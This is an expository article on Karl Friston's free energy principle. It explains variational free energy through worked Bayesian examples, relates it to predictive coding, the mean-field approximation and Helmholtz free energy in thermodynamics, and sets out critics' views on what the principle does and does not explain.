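# Friston's free energy principle as an account of agents

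## What the free energy principle says, and the probability it needs

The free energy principle is a proposal from theoretical neuroscience about how living things keep themselves in order while their surroundings change. It claims that any system which keeps itself in its characteristic states behaves as if it minimises a quantity called variational free energy. Roughly, this quantity measures how badly the system's model of the world accounts for what reaches its senses. The name comes from physics, but the quantity concerns probabilities. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the principle in the mid-2000s as a theory of the cerebral cortex. He soon extended it to agents, meaning systems that act on their surroundings as well as sense them. Friston and Stephan (2007) say in *Free-energy and the brain* that a system can lower its free energy by changing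 its expectations, which amounts to perception, or by changing how it samples the environment, which amounts to action.

Friston set out to explain how animals stay alive. Nearly all the states that the matter in a mammal's body could take up are fatal, yet the animal stays for years within the small fraction that are not. When its temperature drops, for example, it shivers or looks for shelter. *The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect*, which models a disorder of attention, illustrates the idea with blood pressure. Readings from pressure sensors in the arteries almost always fall within a narrow band, so a reading outside the band is improbable for that animal, and dangerous. If improbable readings stay rare, the animal stays within the limits it needs to survive. Friston wanted to explain perception and behaviour in the same terms. According to *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal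 Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, researchers had until then studied the body's resistance to decay, the brain's way of perceiving and learning, and the choice of actions as separate topics, and Friston looked for one quantity whose minimisation would cover them all.

### Inference from a single glance

The principle rests on a few ideas from probability, which a small example is enough to introduce. Gershman (2019) uses a similar example for the same purpose in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*; the numbers here are invented. Someone glances in poor light at the edge of a picture frame, which is either upright or slanted.

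The *hidden state*, x, is the actual state of the world, such as the frame being slanted. The *observation*, o, is what reaches the nervous system, in this case a pattern of firing in the retina of the kind that slanted lines usually cause. The observation can fail to match the hidden state because nerve cells fire noisily and the eye flattens a three-dimensional scene into a two-dimensional image.

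A *generative model* is a joint probability distribution, p(o, x), over observations and the hidden states that cause them. It generates an observation in two steps, first drawing a hidden state, such as a slanted frame, and then drawing a retinal pattern that state might cause. The model is the product of a prior and a likelihood. The *prior*, p(x), gives the probability of each hidden state before the glance. Most frames hang straight, so suppose upright has probability 0.8 and slanted 0.2. The *likelihood*, p(o | x), gives the probability of the observation given a hidden state. Suppose the "slanted" pattern has probability 0.6 when the frame is slanted and 0.1 when it is upright.

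What the viewer wants is the *posterior*, p(x | o), the probability of each hidden state after the glance. *Bayes' rule* supplies it:

p(x | o) = p(o | x) p(x) / p(o), where p(o) is the sum of p(o | x) p(x) over all hidden states x.

Here p(o) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the posterior probability of a slanted frame is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, so one glance has tripled the probability from 0.2. Gershman stresses that Bayes' rule does not determine where a viewer should start. It only requires that beliefs before and after the evidence be consistent with each other. A passenger in a ship's cabin who began with even odds would end at about 0.86 after the same glance, and would be just as consistent.

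The denominator p(o) also defines *surprise*, minus ln p(o), which measures how improbable an observation is under the model. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The "slanted" pattern carries 1.61 nats of surprise for the first viewer and 1.05 for the passenger, so surprise depends on both the observation and the model. Surprise in this sense involves no feeling. A sudden fall in blood pressure has high surprise even in an animal under anaesthetic.

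*Entropy* is average surprise. For the first viewer, the "upright" pattern has probability 0.8 and surprise 0.22, and the average over both patterns is 0.50 nats. If the two patterns were equally likely, the average would be 0.69, the highest possible for two outcomes. An animal whose blood pressure hardly varies has sensory states of low entropy. If its pressure wandered over the whole physical range, the entropy would be high and the animal would soon die.

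Last comes the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a non-negative measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D[q || p] = the sum over x of q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ).

Suppose the viewer ignores the glance and goes on believing 0.8 for upright and 0.2 for slanted, when the posterior is 0.4 and 0.6. The KL divergence of that belief from the posterior is 0.33 nats. It would be zero only if the two were equal. Swapping the distributions gives 0.38, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. When a model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies of observations, average surprise exceeds the entropy of the observations by the divergence of the true frequencies from the model's probabilities. Average surprise therefore can't fall below the entropy, so an animal that keeps its average surprise low must also keep the entropy of its observations low.

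### Why the exact posterior costs too much

Bayes' rule is easy to work out by hand when there are two hidden states. It becomes harder with more states because p(o) is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. A scene with thirty yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible states, and each further feature doubles the number. When the hidden states vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no formula. A brain usually cannot deal with each cause separately and add up the results, because causes interact. *A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) gives the example of one object standing in front of another. The image is not the sum of two separate images, and no processing of it will recover the parts that are out of sight.

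Statisticians get round this by approximating the posterior. They choose a class of simple distributions and search it for the member q that is closest to the posterior, as measured by KL divergence (Schwarz, *The lure of free energy*, a philosopher's blog post from 2013). This q is the *variational density*. A common simplification treats the hidden states as independent of each other. In Gershman's example, someone guessing a stranger's height and weight keeps a separate belief about each and ignores the fact that tall people tend to be heavier. This saves a great deal of computation but introduces systematic errors. For instance, if the hidden states form a sequence, the result can depend on the order in which the data arrive. Psychologists have found errors of this sort in human judgement.

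Measuring directly how far q lies from the posterior would require the posterior, which nobody can compute. Variational free energy depends only on q, the observation and the generative model. It equals the divergence plus the surprise, and the surprise does not depend on q. Adjusting q to lower the free energy therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, without requiring knowledge of the posterior.

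### From Helmholtz to everything that persists

The view of perception behind the free energy principle goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. He saw that images on the retina are ambiguous, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image, and concluded that perception must draw on prior knowledge in a kind of unconscious inference. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* quotes a passage in which he also gives movement a role, comparing each movement that changes how things look to an experiment that tests whether we have understood their arrangement in space.

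Helmholtz also gave his name to a quantity in thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy, whose mathematics appeared in machine learning in the 1990s. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp tried to stop neural networks from memorising small sets of training data by penalising the information in their weights, the numbers that learning adjusts. They imagined a sender who has to transmit the weights and the network's remaining errors to a receiver. The sender draws each weight at random from a distribution that learning has produced. Once the receiver has all the data, he can rerun the learning, reconstruct the distribution and work out which random bits the sender used, so those bits are subtracted from the message length. The net length for each weight is then the KL divergence of its learned distribution from the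 prior. For a more flexible kind of prior, Hinton and van Camp showed that this net length has the form of a Helmholtz free energy, which is expected energy minus entropy, at a temperature of 1. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the coding trick to Wallace in 1990, and points out that the net length of the whole message yields a lower bound on the model evidence, the probability p(o) that a model gives to the data.

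Hinton and Zemel, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, applied the idea to networks that compress an image into a code and then rebuild it. Ideally, the network would pick codes at random according to their posterior probability, but the computation grows exponentially with the size of the code. Their example network had four groups of six units, with one unit active in each group, which gives 1,296 possible codes. Treating the groups as independent reduced this to 24 probabilities. The approximation wastes some bits, and the waste is again a KL divergence, so training pushes the network towards codes for which the approximation is nearly right. On new images of simple curves, the network needed about 25 bits per image, against 40 for one whose 24 units all competed in a single group. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel introduced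 the Helmholtz machine in 1995, which learns by raising an easily computed lower bound on the probability of its data. They suggested that the pathways running up and down the cortex might work in a similar way.

Friston's 2005 paper turned that suggestion into a detailed theory. In it, higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas, and lower areas send back the errors, which is called predictive coding. The theory treats the electrical response to a stimulus as prediction error, which fades as the brain settles on the most likely cause. Learning is a slower change in the connections between neurons that lowers free energy averaged over many stimuli. Friston used the theory to explain why neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus, and why an odd tone in a regular series evokes an extra response. The theory did not cover action, which Friston, James Kilner and Lee Harrison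 added a year later in *A free energy principle for the brain*. The 2007 paper with Stephan built on that work.

*The hierarchically mechanistic mind* traces the principle's spread from perception, learning and action to the evolution and development of the brain, and then to the characteristic properties of life. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) extend it beyond living things. They ask, "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas biologists usually ask what things must do in order to exist. Their answer covers anything that has a statistical boundary and a set of states to which it keeps returning. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) lists applications in psychiatry, robotics, physics and economics, and *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) applies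 the principle to the design of everyday objects.

### Three claims under one name

The free energy principle has been widened so much that its name now covers very different kinds of claims, and much of the dispute over the principle comes from confusing them with one another.

One is that brains carry out approximate Bayesian inference. This is an empirical hypothesis, older than Friston's work, and free energy adds less to it than one might expect. Gershman shows that if q may be any distribution, minimising free energy yields the exact posterior, so the two theories make identical predictions for passive perception. They differ only under further assumptions. Predictive coding, for instance, assumes a hierarchical model, a variational density made of independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) parts, a simplified formula for the free energy and a particular method of minimising it. If experiments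 went against predictive coding, any of these assumptions could be wrong. Schwarz adds that a brain might approximate the posterior by drawing random samples, without ever calculating free energy. One could still say that it lowers free energy, since its beliefs end up near the posterior, but that would not explain how it does so.

A separate claim is that agents act to reduce free energy. This does not follow from the claim about brains, because an animal could work out the state of the world by Bayes' rule and then choose whatever it expects to bring the most reward, as in standard decision theory. Schwarz argues that even if action does minimise some free energy, it is a different one from the free energy of perception. In perception a belief moves towards the posterior, whereas in action the world has to move towards some target, and something must set that target.

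In its broadest form, the free energy principle claims that anything that persists can be described as if it minimised free energy. Friston and colleagues call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which describes the flight of every ball but doesn't teach anyone how to throw one. They regard it as mathematics about things defined in a certain way, so observation cannot refute it. It yields a falsifiable theory only when someone commits to a specific generative model for a specific system.

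The broadest claim gives little support to the other two. Schwarz grants that organisms must stay within their typical states but denies that anything follows about how they do so. A thermostat with a bending metal strip holds a room within a degree or two, and nobody supposes that it computes a posterior. Defenders can reply that it still behaves as if it had one. That is enough for the broadest claim but not for the claim about brains, because neuroscientists want to know whether the cortex computes anything like a posterior. Answering that question requires evidence from the cortex, which a theorem about persisting things cannot provide.

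## Variational free energy: definition and a worked example

Variational free energy measures how badly a belief about hidden states fits a generative model, given one observation. For each hidden state x, take the logarithm of the probability that the belief q gives to x, and subtract the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to x and the observation together. Free energy is the average of these differences under q:

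F = the sum over x of q(x) [ ln q(x) − ln p(o, x) ].

An integral replaces the sum when hidden states vary continuously. F is a single number, in nats, that depends on the belief, the observation and the model. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, call q "a slightly mysterious construct", because it can start out as any distribution that the agent's internal states specify. It becomes a sensible belief about the world only as F falls.

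### Rewriting the definition

The same number can take several forms, depending on how one factors the joint probability p(o, x). To compare F with surprise, write the joint probability as p(x | o) p(o). The factor p(o) is the same for every x, so its logarithm comes out of the average:

F = D[ q(x) || p(x | o) ] − ln p(o).

Free energy is therefore the KL divergence from q to the posterior p, plus the surprise. The divergence cannot be negative, because the logarithm of a positive number z never exceeds z − 1. The average under q of ln(p/q), which is minus the divergence, is therefore at most the average under q of p/q − 1. That average is the sum of p minus the sum of q, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0 because both are probability distributions. So F is never below the surprise, and equals it only when q is the posterior.

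By the same formula, minimising F over every possible q gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, because only the posterior brings the divergence to zero. This result is usually called the variational characterisation of Bayes' rule (Gottwald and Braun, 2020, *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*).

Leaving the joint probability whole gives a form that explains the name:

F = the average under q of −ln p(o, x), minus the entropy of q.

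By analogy with physics, −ln p(o, x) is called the energy of the hidden state x, although it is not a physical energy. A state has high energy if the model assigns a low joint probability to that state and the observation. Without the entropy term, the best belief would put all its probability on the most probable state. The entropy term favours beliefs that spread probability over more states.

Splitting the joint probability into likelihood and prior, p(o | x) p(x), gives a form that statisticians use to compare models:

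F = D[ q(x) || p(x) ] − the average under q of ln p(o | x).

The divergence is the *complexity*, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The average subtracted from it is the *accuracy*, which measures how well the states the agent believes in predict what it observed. Moving the belief further from the prior lowers F only if accuracy increases by more than complexity does.

Machine learning researchers usually maximise minus F, which they call the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, because it never exceeds ln p(o), the logarithm of the model evidence. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) derives it by the steps above, and *The Free Energy Principle*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, confirms that the two fields mean the same quantity. Signs often cause confusion. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception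 and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) writes F for the negative free energy, so the animal in its examples maximises F. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes free energy as non-negative. That is right for discrete observations, whose probabilities cannot exceed 1. A continuous probability density can exceed 1, and then both the surprise and F may be negative, although F still cannot fall below the surprise.

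### An animal that smells nothing

Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 that food is near and 0.1 that it is far. The animal smells food with probability 0.8 if food is near and 0.2 if it is far. It sniffs and smells nothing.

The model gives this observation a probability of 0.2 when food is near and 0.8 when it is far. The joint probabilities are therefore 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "near, no smell" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "far, no smell". They add up to p(o) = 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26 = 1.347 nats.

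Before the animal revises its belief, q is still the prior, and

F = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.18) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.08) = 1.448 + 0.022 = 1.471,

with small differences due to rounding. The posterior probability that food is near is 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.692. When q takes that value, F falls to 1.347, the same as the surprise. The table gives the parts of F for these two beliefs and for two others that the animal might have adopted.

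| Belief that food is near | Divergence from posterior | Expected energy | Entropy | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the prior) | 0.124 | 1.796 | 0.325 | 0 | −1.471 | 1.471 |
| 0.692 (the posterior) | 0 | 1.964 | 0.617 | 0.164 | −1.183 | 1.347 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 2.120 | 0.693 | 0.511 | −0.916 | 1.427 |
| 1 (certain) | 0.368 | 1.715 | 0 | 0.105 | −1.609 | 1.715 |

Moving from the prior to the posterior improves accuracy by 0.288 nats and adds 0.164 nats of complexity, so F falls by 0.124. Moving further, to even odds, would improve accuracy by another 0.267, since "far" predicts the lack of smell better than "near" does. But it would also increase complexity by another 0.347, so F would rise by 0.080. An animal that cared only about accuracy would become certain after one sniff that food was far, and its F would be 2.526.

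Expected energy goes up as the animal's belief improves, because the posterior gives more weight to "far", which has the higher energy. Free energy F still falls, because entropy goes up by more.

The remaining 1.347 nats are the surprise, which no change of belief will reduce. If the animal had smelled food, the surprise would have been only 0.301 nats. The animal could move to try to smell food, which is how action enters Friston's theory.

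### Why F can be computed when surprise cannot

In a world with two hidden states, anyone can work out the surprise by adding 0.18 to 0.08. The example nevertheless shows how to avoid that addition. Let b be the belief that food is near. The slope of F as b changes is

ln( b / 0.18 ) − ln( (1 − b) / 0.08 ),

which is zero when b / (1 − b) = 0.18 / 0.08 = 2.25, so b = 0.692. This calculation finds the posterior from the two joint probabilities, without using their total. Gottwald and Braun describe the general procedure as fitting a distribution to the shape of a function that nobody has normalised. The total then comes out at the end, because the lowest value of F is the surprise.

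The advantage of F over surprise is that it takes less computation to evaluate. Papers on the free energy principle often explain the advantage instead in terms of what an agent has access to. *Perception and self-organized instability*, for instance, contrasts free energy with surprise on the grounds that free energy depends only on sensory states and on the internal states that encode q. But surprise, as defined here, depends only on the sensory states and the agent's own model, and the agent needs that model to evaluate F as well, so access alone can't be the difference.

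F can be easier to compute than surprise, even though its definition also contains a sum over every hidden state. Surprise is the logarithm of a sum, which doesn't break into smaller parts, whereas F is an average of logarithms. Most models are products of many factors, each involving only a few variables, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of separate terms. If q treats the variables as independent, one can average each term using only the few variables that appear in it.

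Blei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that sorts observations into clusters whose centres are unknown. With K clusters and n observations, there are K to the power n possible assignments, and the model evidence is a sum over all of them. For three clusters and twenty observations, that is about 3.5 billion terms, each containing an integral. A belief in which all the unknowns are independent needs sixty probabilities for the assignments, plus a mean and a variance for each of the three centres. An algorithm can improve these numbers a few at a time, lowering F at each step.

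F is easy to compute only when q is simple. Minimising it over unrestricted beliefs would be no easier than computing the posterior directly. Friston's claim that a brain can minimise free energy therefore depends on the brain restricting itself to simple beliefs.

### What a simple belief costs

If the posterior is not among the beliefs that an agent can hold, the divergence never reaches zero and F stays above the surprise. The last row of the table illustrates an extreme case, in which the animal could only be certain that food is near or certain that it is not. After smelling nothing, its best option would be certainty that food is near, with an F of 1.715, 0.368 above the surprise. It would reach the same belief if it did smell food, so smell would not affect what it believed.

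Treating hidden states as independent, which statisticians call the *mean-field* approximation, has a less obvious drawback. If both quantities in Gershman's example of a stranger's height and weight are rescaled to have a variance of 1, and the posterior is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, the independent Gaussian belief with the lowest F has the right means but gives each quantity a variance of only 0.19. This happens because the divergence is taken in the direction D[q || p], which heavily penalises a belief for giving probability to combinations that the posterior makes very unlikely, such as very tall and very light, but penalises it much less for leaving out combinations that the posterior allows. A belief that ignores the correlation can avoid the unlikely combinations only by concentrating its probability near the means.

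Margossian (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proves that an independent Gaussian belief of this kind always understates both the variance of each quantity and the entropy of the whole. In the example, shrinking the variances removes 1.66 nats of entropy. Breaking the link between height and weight restores 0.83, because independent quantities are more uncertain taken together than correlated ones with the same variances, so the belief's entropy is 0.83 nats too low. With many hidden states, the entropy error per state can become negligible even though every variance remains too small by the same factor.

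The means are usually much more reliable. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) shows that, for a broad class of models and given enough data, the mean-field estimate of a model's parameters is very close to the mean of the exact posterior. An animal that only had to act on its best guess might therefore lose little by using this approximation, but one that had to decide whether to keep looking for evidence could lose more, because it would tend to be overconfident.

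Statisticians can often use random sampling instead of variational methods. Blei and colleagues would use sampling for a small data set that took twenty years to collect, since it approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. They would use variational methods for a billion text documents, where speed matters more and nobody needs precise uncertainty estimates. The brain seems closer to the second case because it has to interpret a scene in a fraction of a second, which makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that it uses variational methods.

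A restricted q also weakens the link between free energy and surprise. Surprise cannot exceed F, but it can rise while F falls. If F drops from 3.0 to 2.5 as an agent's model or its observation changes, surprise might rise from 2.0 to 2.4, with the gap shrinking from 1.0 to 0.1. Blei and colleagues raise the same problem for statisticians who choose between models by comparing their evidence lower bounds. They note that this sometimes works in practice but has no theoretical justification.

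### When free energy becomes prediction error

Accounts of Friston's theory often say that the brain minimises *prediction error*, the difference between what it predicts and what it receives. This is a special case of minimising F that requires several assumptions. *The free energy principle for action and perception* first assumes that q is a Gaussian with mean μ, which internal states of the brain encode. It then assumes that q is sharply peaked and that the energy varies smoothly, so the expected energy is close to the energy at μ plus a small correction for the width of q. The curvature of the energy at μ determines the best width, so only μ remains to be found. Buckley and colleagues then drop the width term and use the energy at μ as their approximation to F.

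The generative model has to be Gaussian too. Suppose that the agent expects a hidden state x to lie around a prior mean m, with variance V_x, and an observation to lie around g(x), with variance V_o, where g describes how hidden states produce observations. Minus the logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance divided by twice the variance, plus a term for the variance itself. The energy at μ is therefore

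(o − g(μ))² / (2 V_o) + (μ − m)² / (2 V_x) + terms that do not depend on μ.

The first part is a sensory prediction error, and the second measures how far the current guess is from prior expectation. Dividing by the variance makes errors from reliable sources count for more. Neuroscientists call the inverse of the variance *precision*, so they call the weighted error a precision-weighted prediction error.

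Bogacz works through a case in which an animal judges the size of a piece of food by the light it reflects. Light intensity is the square of the size, plus noise. The animal expects a size of 3 and observes an intensity of 2, and both variances are 1. If the animal guesses 3, it predicts an intensity of 9, and the two error terms total 24.5. Gradually adjusting the guess to reduce this total brings it to about 1.57, where the total is 1.13. The light alone would give 1.41, so the prior raises the estimate slightly. If the light sensor were less reliable, with a variance of 10, the estimate would be about 2.06, closer to the expected size.

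A small network of idealised neurons can do this calculation. In Bogacz's version, one unit holds the current guess and two others hold the errors, each divided by its variance. The errors push the guess up or down until their effects balance. The connection strengths store the prior mean and the variances. The network can learn these from experience through small adjustments to each connection, which depend only on the connection's current strength and the activity of the two units it joins. This makes the scheme attractive as a *process theory*, a testable hypothesis about how a particular system carries out what a general principle describes. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) classifies predictive coding as a process theory, distinct from the principle itself.

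Bogacz derives his simplified formula by shrinking q to a single point. For a continuous hidden state, the entropy of such a belief is minus infinity, which would make F infinite, so he sets the entropy aside as a constant and minimises the rest. The remaining quantity is no longer an upper bound on surprise. In the food-size example, the energy at the best guess is 2.97 nats with all constants included, whereas the surprise, found by adding up the probabilities numerically, is 3.24. The procedure still finds the most probable size, but the argument that lowering F limits surprise does not apply to the sum of squared errors.

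Buckley and colleagues also conclude that, under these assumptions, the brain would represent only the most likely causes of its sensations, not a full distribution over them. Uncertainty would enter through the variances of the generative model. Such a brain could represent its light sensor as unreliable without separately representing its uncertainty about the size of this particular piece of food.

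Finding prediction errors in the cortex would not show that the brain minimises free energy. Gottwald and Braun point out that coding schemes based on prediction error existed before anyone connected them with free energy, and that minimising such errors already follows from maximum likelihood estimation, the older method of choosing the parameter values that make the data most probable. Evidence for free energy minimisation in particular would have to be something the older theories don't predict.

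### An error measure

Buckley and colleagues say that free energy is not a directly measurable physical quantity, because it depends on interpreting variables in the brain as encoding probability distributions. Two researchers could record the same neurons and calculate different values of F if they assumed different models or codes, and the definition of F doesn't determine which of them is right.

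Gottwald and Braun compare saying that a belief minimises F to saying that a number x minimises the squared error (x − y)² for a given y. Both statements describe a good fit, and neither explains where the target came from. Other error measures would have their minimum in the same place, so F is partly chosen for convenience. In the example of the missing smell, the target was a model in which food is near nine times out of ten. The arithmetic would have been the same for a doctor who expected a positive test result and got a negative one. It doesn't explain why an animal should have that model, or why it should matter to the animal whether food is near. Gottwald and Braun conclude that the biological content of the free energy principle has to come from somewhere else. In Friston's theory it comes from homeostasis, the ability of a living thing to keep variables such as its blood sugar within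 the range it needs.

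## How it differs from Helmholtz free energy

Helmholtz free energy is a property of physical systems such as gases, batteries and cells. It limits how much work a system can do while its surroundings hold it at a steady temperature:

A = U − TS.

Here U is the system's average energy in joules, T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, and S is the entropy in joules per kelvin. The work the system does cannot exceed the fall in A. Gottwald and Braun explain the subtracted term with a box of gas. If all the molecules move left, they can drive a turbine. If they have the same energy but move in random directions, the turbine can capture only part of it.

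Even thermodynamic entropy is related to information. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013) show this in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* with the example of a gas in a box. A piston compresses the gas into half of the box, slowly enough that heat escapes and the temperature stays constant. The internal energy U of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, so U does not change, and all the work goes into lowering the entropy. If the box contains a single particle, the work is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. After the compression, an observer knows which half of the box the particle is in.

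### An exact match

A physical system in contact with warm surroundings keeps exchanging small amounts of heat with them, so its microscopic state x varies. At equilibrium, the probability of each state follows the *Boltzmann distribution*:

p(x) = exp(−E(x) / kT) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E(x) / kT) over all states.

States with low energy E(x) are therefore more probable. The free energy at equilibrium is −kT ln Z.

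Now take a generative model and an observation o, and give each state the energy

E(x) = −kT ln p(o, x).

If E(x) is chosen so that exp(−E(x) / kT) equals p(o, x), then Z is p(o). The Boltzmann distribution becomes p(o, x) / p(o), which is the posterior, and the equilibrium free energy becomes kT times the surprise. If the states have some other distribution q, the Helmholtz free energy A is kT times the variational free energy of q.

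The animal that sniffed for food and smelled nothing has a model that assigns a joint probability of 0.18 to "near, no smell" and 0.08 to "far, no smell". The physical counterpart is a system with two energy levels, such as a molecule that can take two shapes. At 300 K, kT is about 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

| In the animal's inference | Nats | In the two-level system at 300 K | 10⁻²¹ joules |
|---|---|---|---|
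| −ln p(o, x) for "near" | 1.715 | Energy of the lower level | 7.10 |
| −ln p(o, x) for "far" | 2.526 | Energy of the upper level | 10.46 |
| F before the animal revises its belief | 1.471 | Free energy with 90% of molecules in the lower level | 6.09 |
| Surprise | 1.347 | Free energy at equilibrium | 5.58 |
| Divergence of the prior from the posterior | 0.124 | Work available on the way to equilibrium | 0.51 |

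At equilibrium, 69.2% of the molecules are in the lower level, just as the posterior probability that food is near is 0.692. If experimenters prepare many molecules with 90% in the lower level and leave them alone, the share drifts down to 69.2%, and the experimenters can no longer obtain any work from them.

The experimenters can collect the work if they can shift the upper level, for example with an electric field. They first raise it by 1.386 kT, too fast for any molecule to change shape. This takes an average of 0.139 kT of work per molecule, because only a tenth of the molecules are in the upper level. The gap between the levels is now 2.197 kT. At that gap, the equilibrium share in the lower level is 90%, so the share no longer drifts. They then lower the upper level very slowly. As the gap narrows, more molecules draw heat from the surroundings and move into the upper level, and the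 experimenters get back 0.262 kT of work per molecule. The net gain is 0.124 kT per molecule, the same number as the error in the animal's unrevised belief.

The upper bound that makes variational free energy useful in statistics also exists in physics. To estimate the free energy of a magnet whose atoms all affect one another, a physicist can treat the atoms as independent and find the independent distribution with the lowest free energy. The answer is never below the true value. Wang uses this bound in *Variational Methods in Statistical Thermodynamics* to derive an approximate theory of the Ising model, a lattice of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Minimising the variational free energy changes only the physicist's approximation, and the magnet, which is already at equilibrium, stays the same.

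### Where the match stops

Sengupta and colleagues, including Friston, write that variational free energy "is not the Helmholtz free energy". Helmholtz free energy depends on the probabilities of a system's own physical states, whereas variational free energy depends on the probabilities about the outside world that those states represent. Either can change without the other. If a forecaster crosses out "90% chance of rain" on a sheet of paper and writes "50%", the entropy of the forecast rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, but the entropy of the paper hardly changes. Warming the paper raises its entropy by a huge amount without changing the forecast.

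The word "energy" also has different meanings. In Friston's theory, it refers to −ln p(o, x), which depends on the animal's model. An animal that learned that food was scarcer than it had thought would assign different values to this quantity after the same sniff. A molecule's energies depend on the forces between its parts, and adopting a new model doesn't change them. Physicists may, however, add the same constant to all of a system's energies, because only differences affect how it behaves. Adding a constant to both of the animal's values would leave its posterior the same but change the surprise. So the surprise, which Friston says animals keep low, corresponds to a physical quantity whose value depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

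Converting nats into joules requires a temperature, which a belief does not have. In physics, temperature sets the weight of entropy relative to energy. Heating the two-level system to 600 K without changing its energies would reduce the share in the lower level from 69.2% to 60%, and cooling it to 150 K would raise it to 83.5%. Only the share at 300 K agrees with Bayes' rule, because the energies were calculated from the probabilities using that temperature.

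When a system is in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, its Helmholtz free energy falls as it moves towards equilibrium, because total entropy does not decrease (the second law of thermodynamics). No such law moves a belief towards the posterior. The forecaster's "90%" stays on the paper until someone revises it, whatever the weather does, and a brain uses fuel to revise its beliefs.

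The greatest difference for an organism is that minimizing Helmholtz free energy would kill it, while minimizing variational free energy would do it no harm. Helmholtz free energy is lowest at thermal equilibrium, when the system can do no more work. For an organism this means death, as Kiefer points out in *Psychophysical identity and free energy* (2020). Collell and Fauquet (2015), in *Brain activity and cognition*, describe a neuron that is ready to fire as a store of free energy, mostly in ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Firing uses some of the store, and the blood brings oxygen and glucose to refill it. A living brain therefore has to keep its Helmholtz free energy well above the minimum. Variational free energy is lowest when a belief fits the evidence and the prior as well as it can.

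Friston and Stephan's 2007 paper takes its vocabulary from physics, but it defines free energy as a bound on surprise, and the definition does not involve joules or temperature. According to Collell and Fauquet, Friston and Stephan call the average of −ln p(o, x) the "expected Gibbs energy". This label can mislead because physicists also use a Gibbs free energy, which *Free energy*, lecture notes from Imperial College London, gives as U − TS + PV, where P is pressure and V is volume. Friston and Stephan also say that organisms have to avoid phase transitions, abrupt changes such as melting, that would alter their physical structure. This gives an organism a reason to keep surprise low, but it does not make surprise a form of energy.

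### Free energy from constraints

Gottwald and Braun distinguish variational free energy from what they call *free energy from constraints*, which they introduce with a puzzle. Someone throws a large number of dice and reports only that the average was 2, though fair dice usually average about 3.5. The task is to work out how many dice showed each number.

Many answers fit, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one with the highest entropy. The justification is that far more arrangements of the dice produce this answer than any other with the same average. It works out at about 48% ones, 25% twos and so on down to 2% sixes, with each number roughly half as common as the one before. This is a Boltzmann distribution in which the number of dots takes the place of energy. One finds it by minimising

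the average number of dots − (1/β) × entropy,

where β is a number that one adjusts until the average comes out at 2. Helmholtz free energy is the special case in which the known average is a physical energy and 1/β is kT.

The same kind of trade-off appears in models of *bounded rationality*, which describe decision-makers who have limited time or ability to think. An animal that is fleeing from a predator starts with a default distribution p₀ over its escape routes. Thinking changes this to a distribution p, and the best p maximises

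average utility − (1/β) × D[p || p₀].

The utility of a route is how good it is for the animal, and the divergence represents the effort of thinking. In the solution, each route's probability is proportional to its default probability times exp(β × utility).

Suppose there are two routes, with utilities of 2 and 1, and the animal would otherwise choose at random. If β is 1, it should take the better route 73% of the time. This yields 1.73 on average, minus a penalty of 0.11 for thinking, which leaves 1.62. Always taking the better route would yield 2, but the penalty would be 0.69, which leaves 1.31. That is less than the 1.5 the animal would average by choosing at random, which has no penalty. As β rises, thinking is penalized less and the animal should take the better route more often.

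Researchers can test such models by comparing people's performance with the best possible at each information cost, and by relating that cost to reaction times. One weakness Gottwald and Braun see is that the cost depends only on the distributions before and after deliberation, so it doesn't show how to trade time against memory or power. Another is that finding the best trade-off itself takes thought, so an agent that tried to find it would have to decide how much thought to spend on that, and so on without end. They suggest avoiding this regress by treating the model as a description of behaviour, without assuming that the agent reasons about its own costs.

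One of these free energies is easy to convert into the other mathematically. If the options are hidden states, the default is the prior, the utility is ln p(o | x) and β is 1, the quantity to maximise is accuracy minus complexity, which equals −F. Gottwald and Braun nevertheless consider the two "inherently distinct" because they have different purposes. People use free energy from constraints to balance two competing aims, with the constraint determining β, but they use variational free energy only to approximate the posterior.

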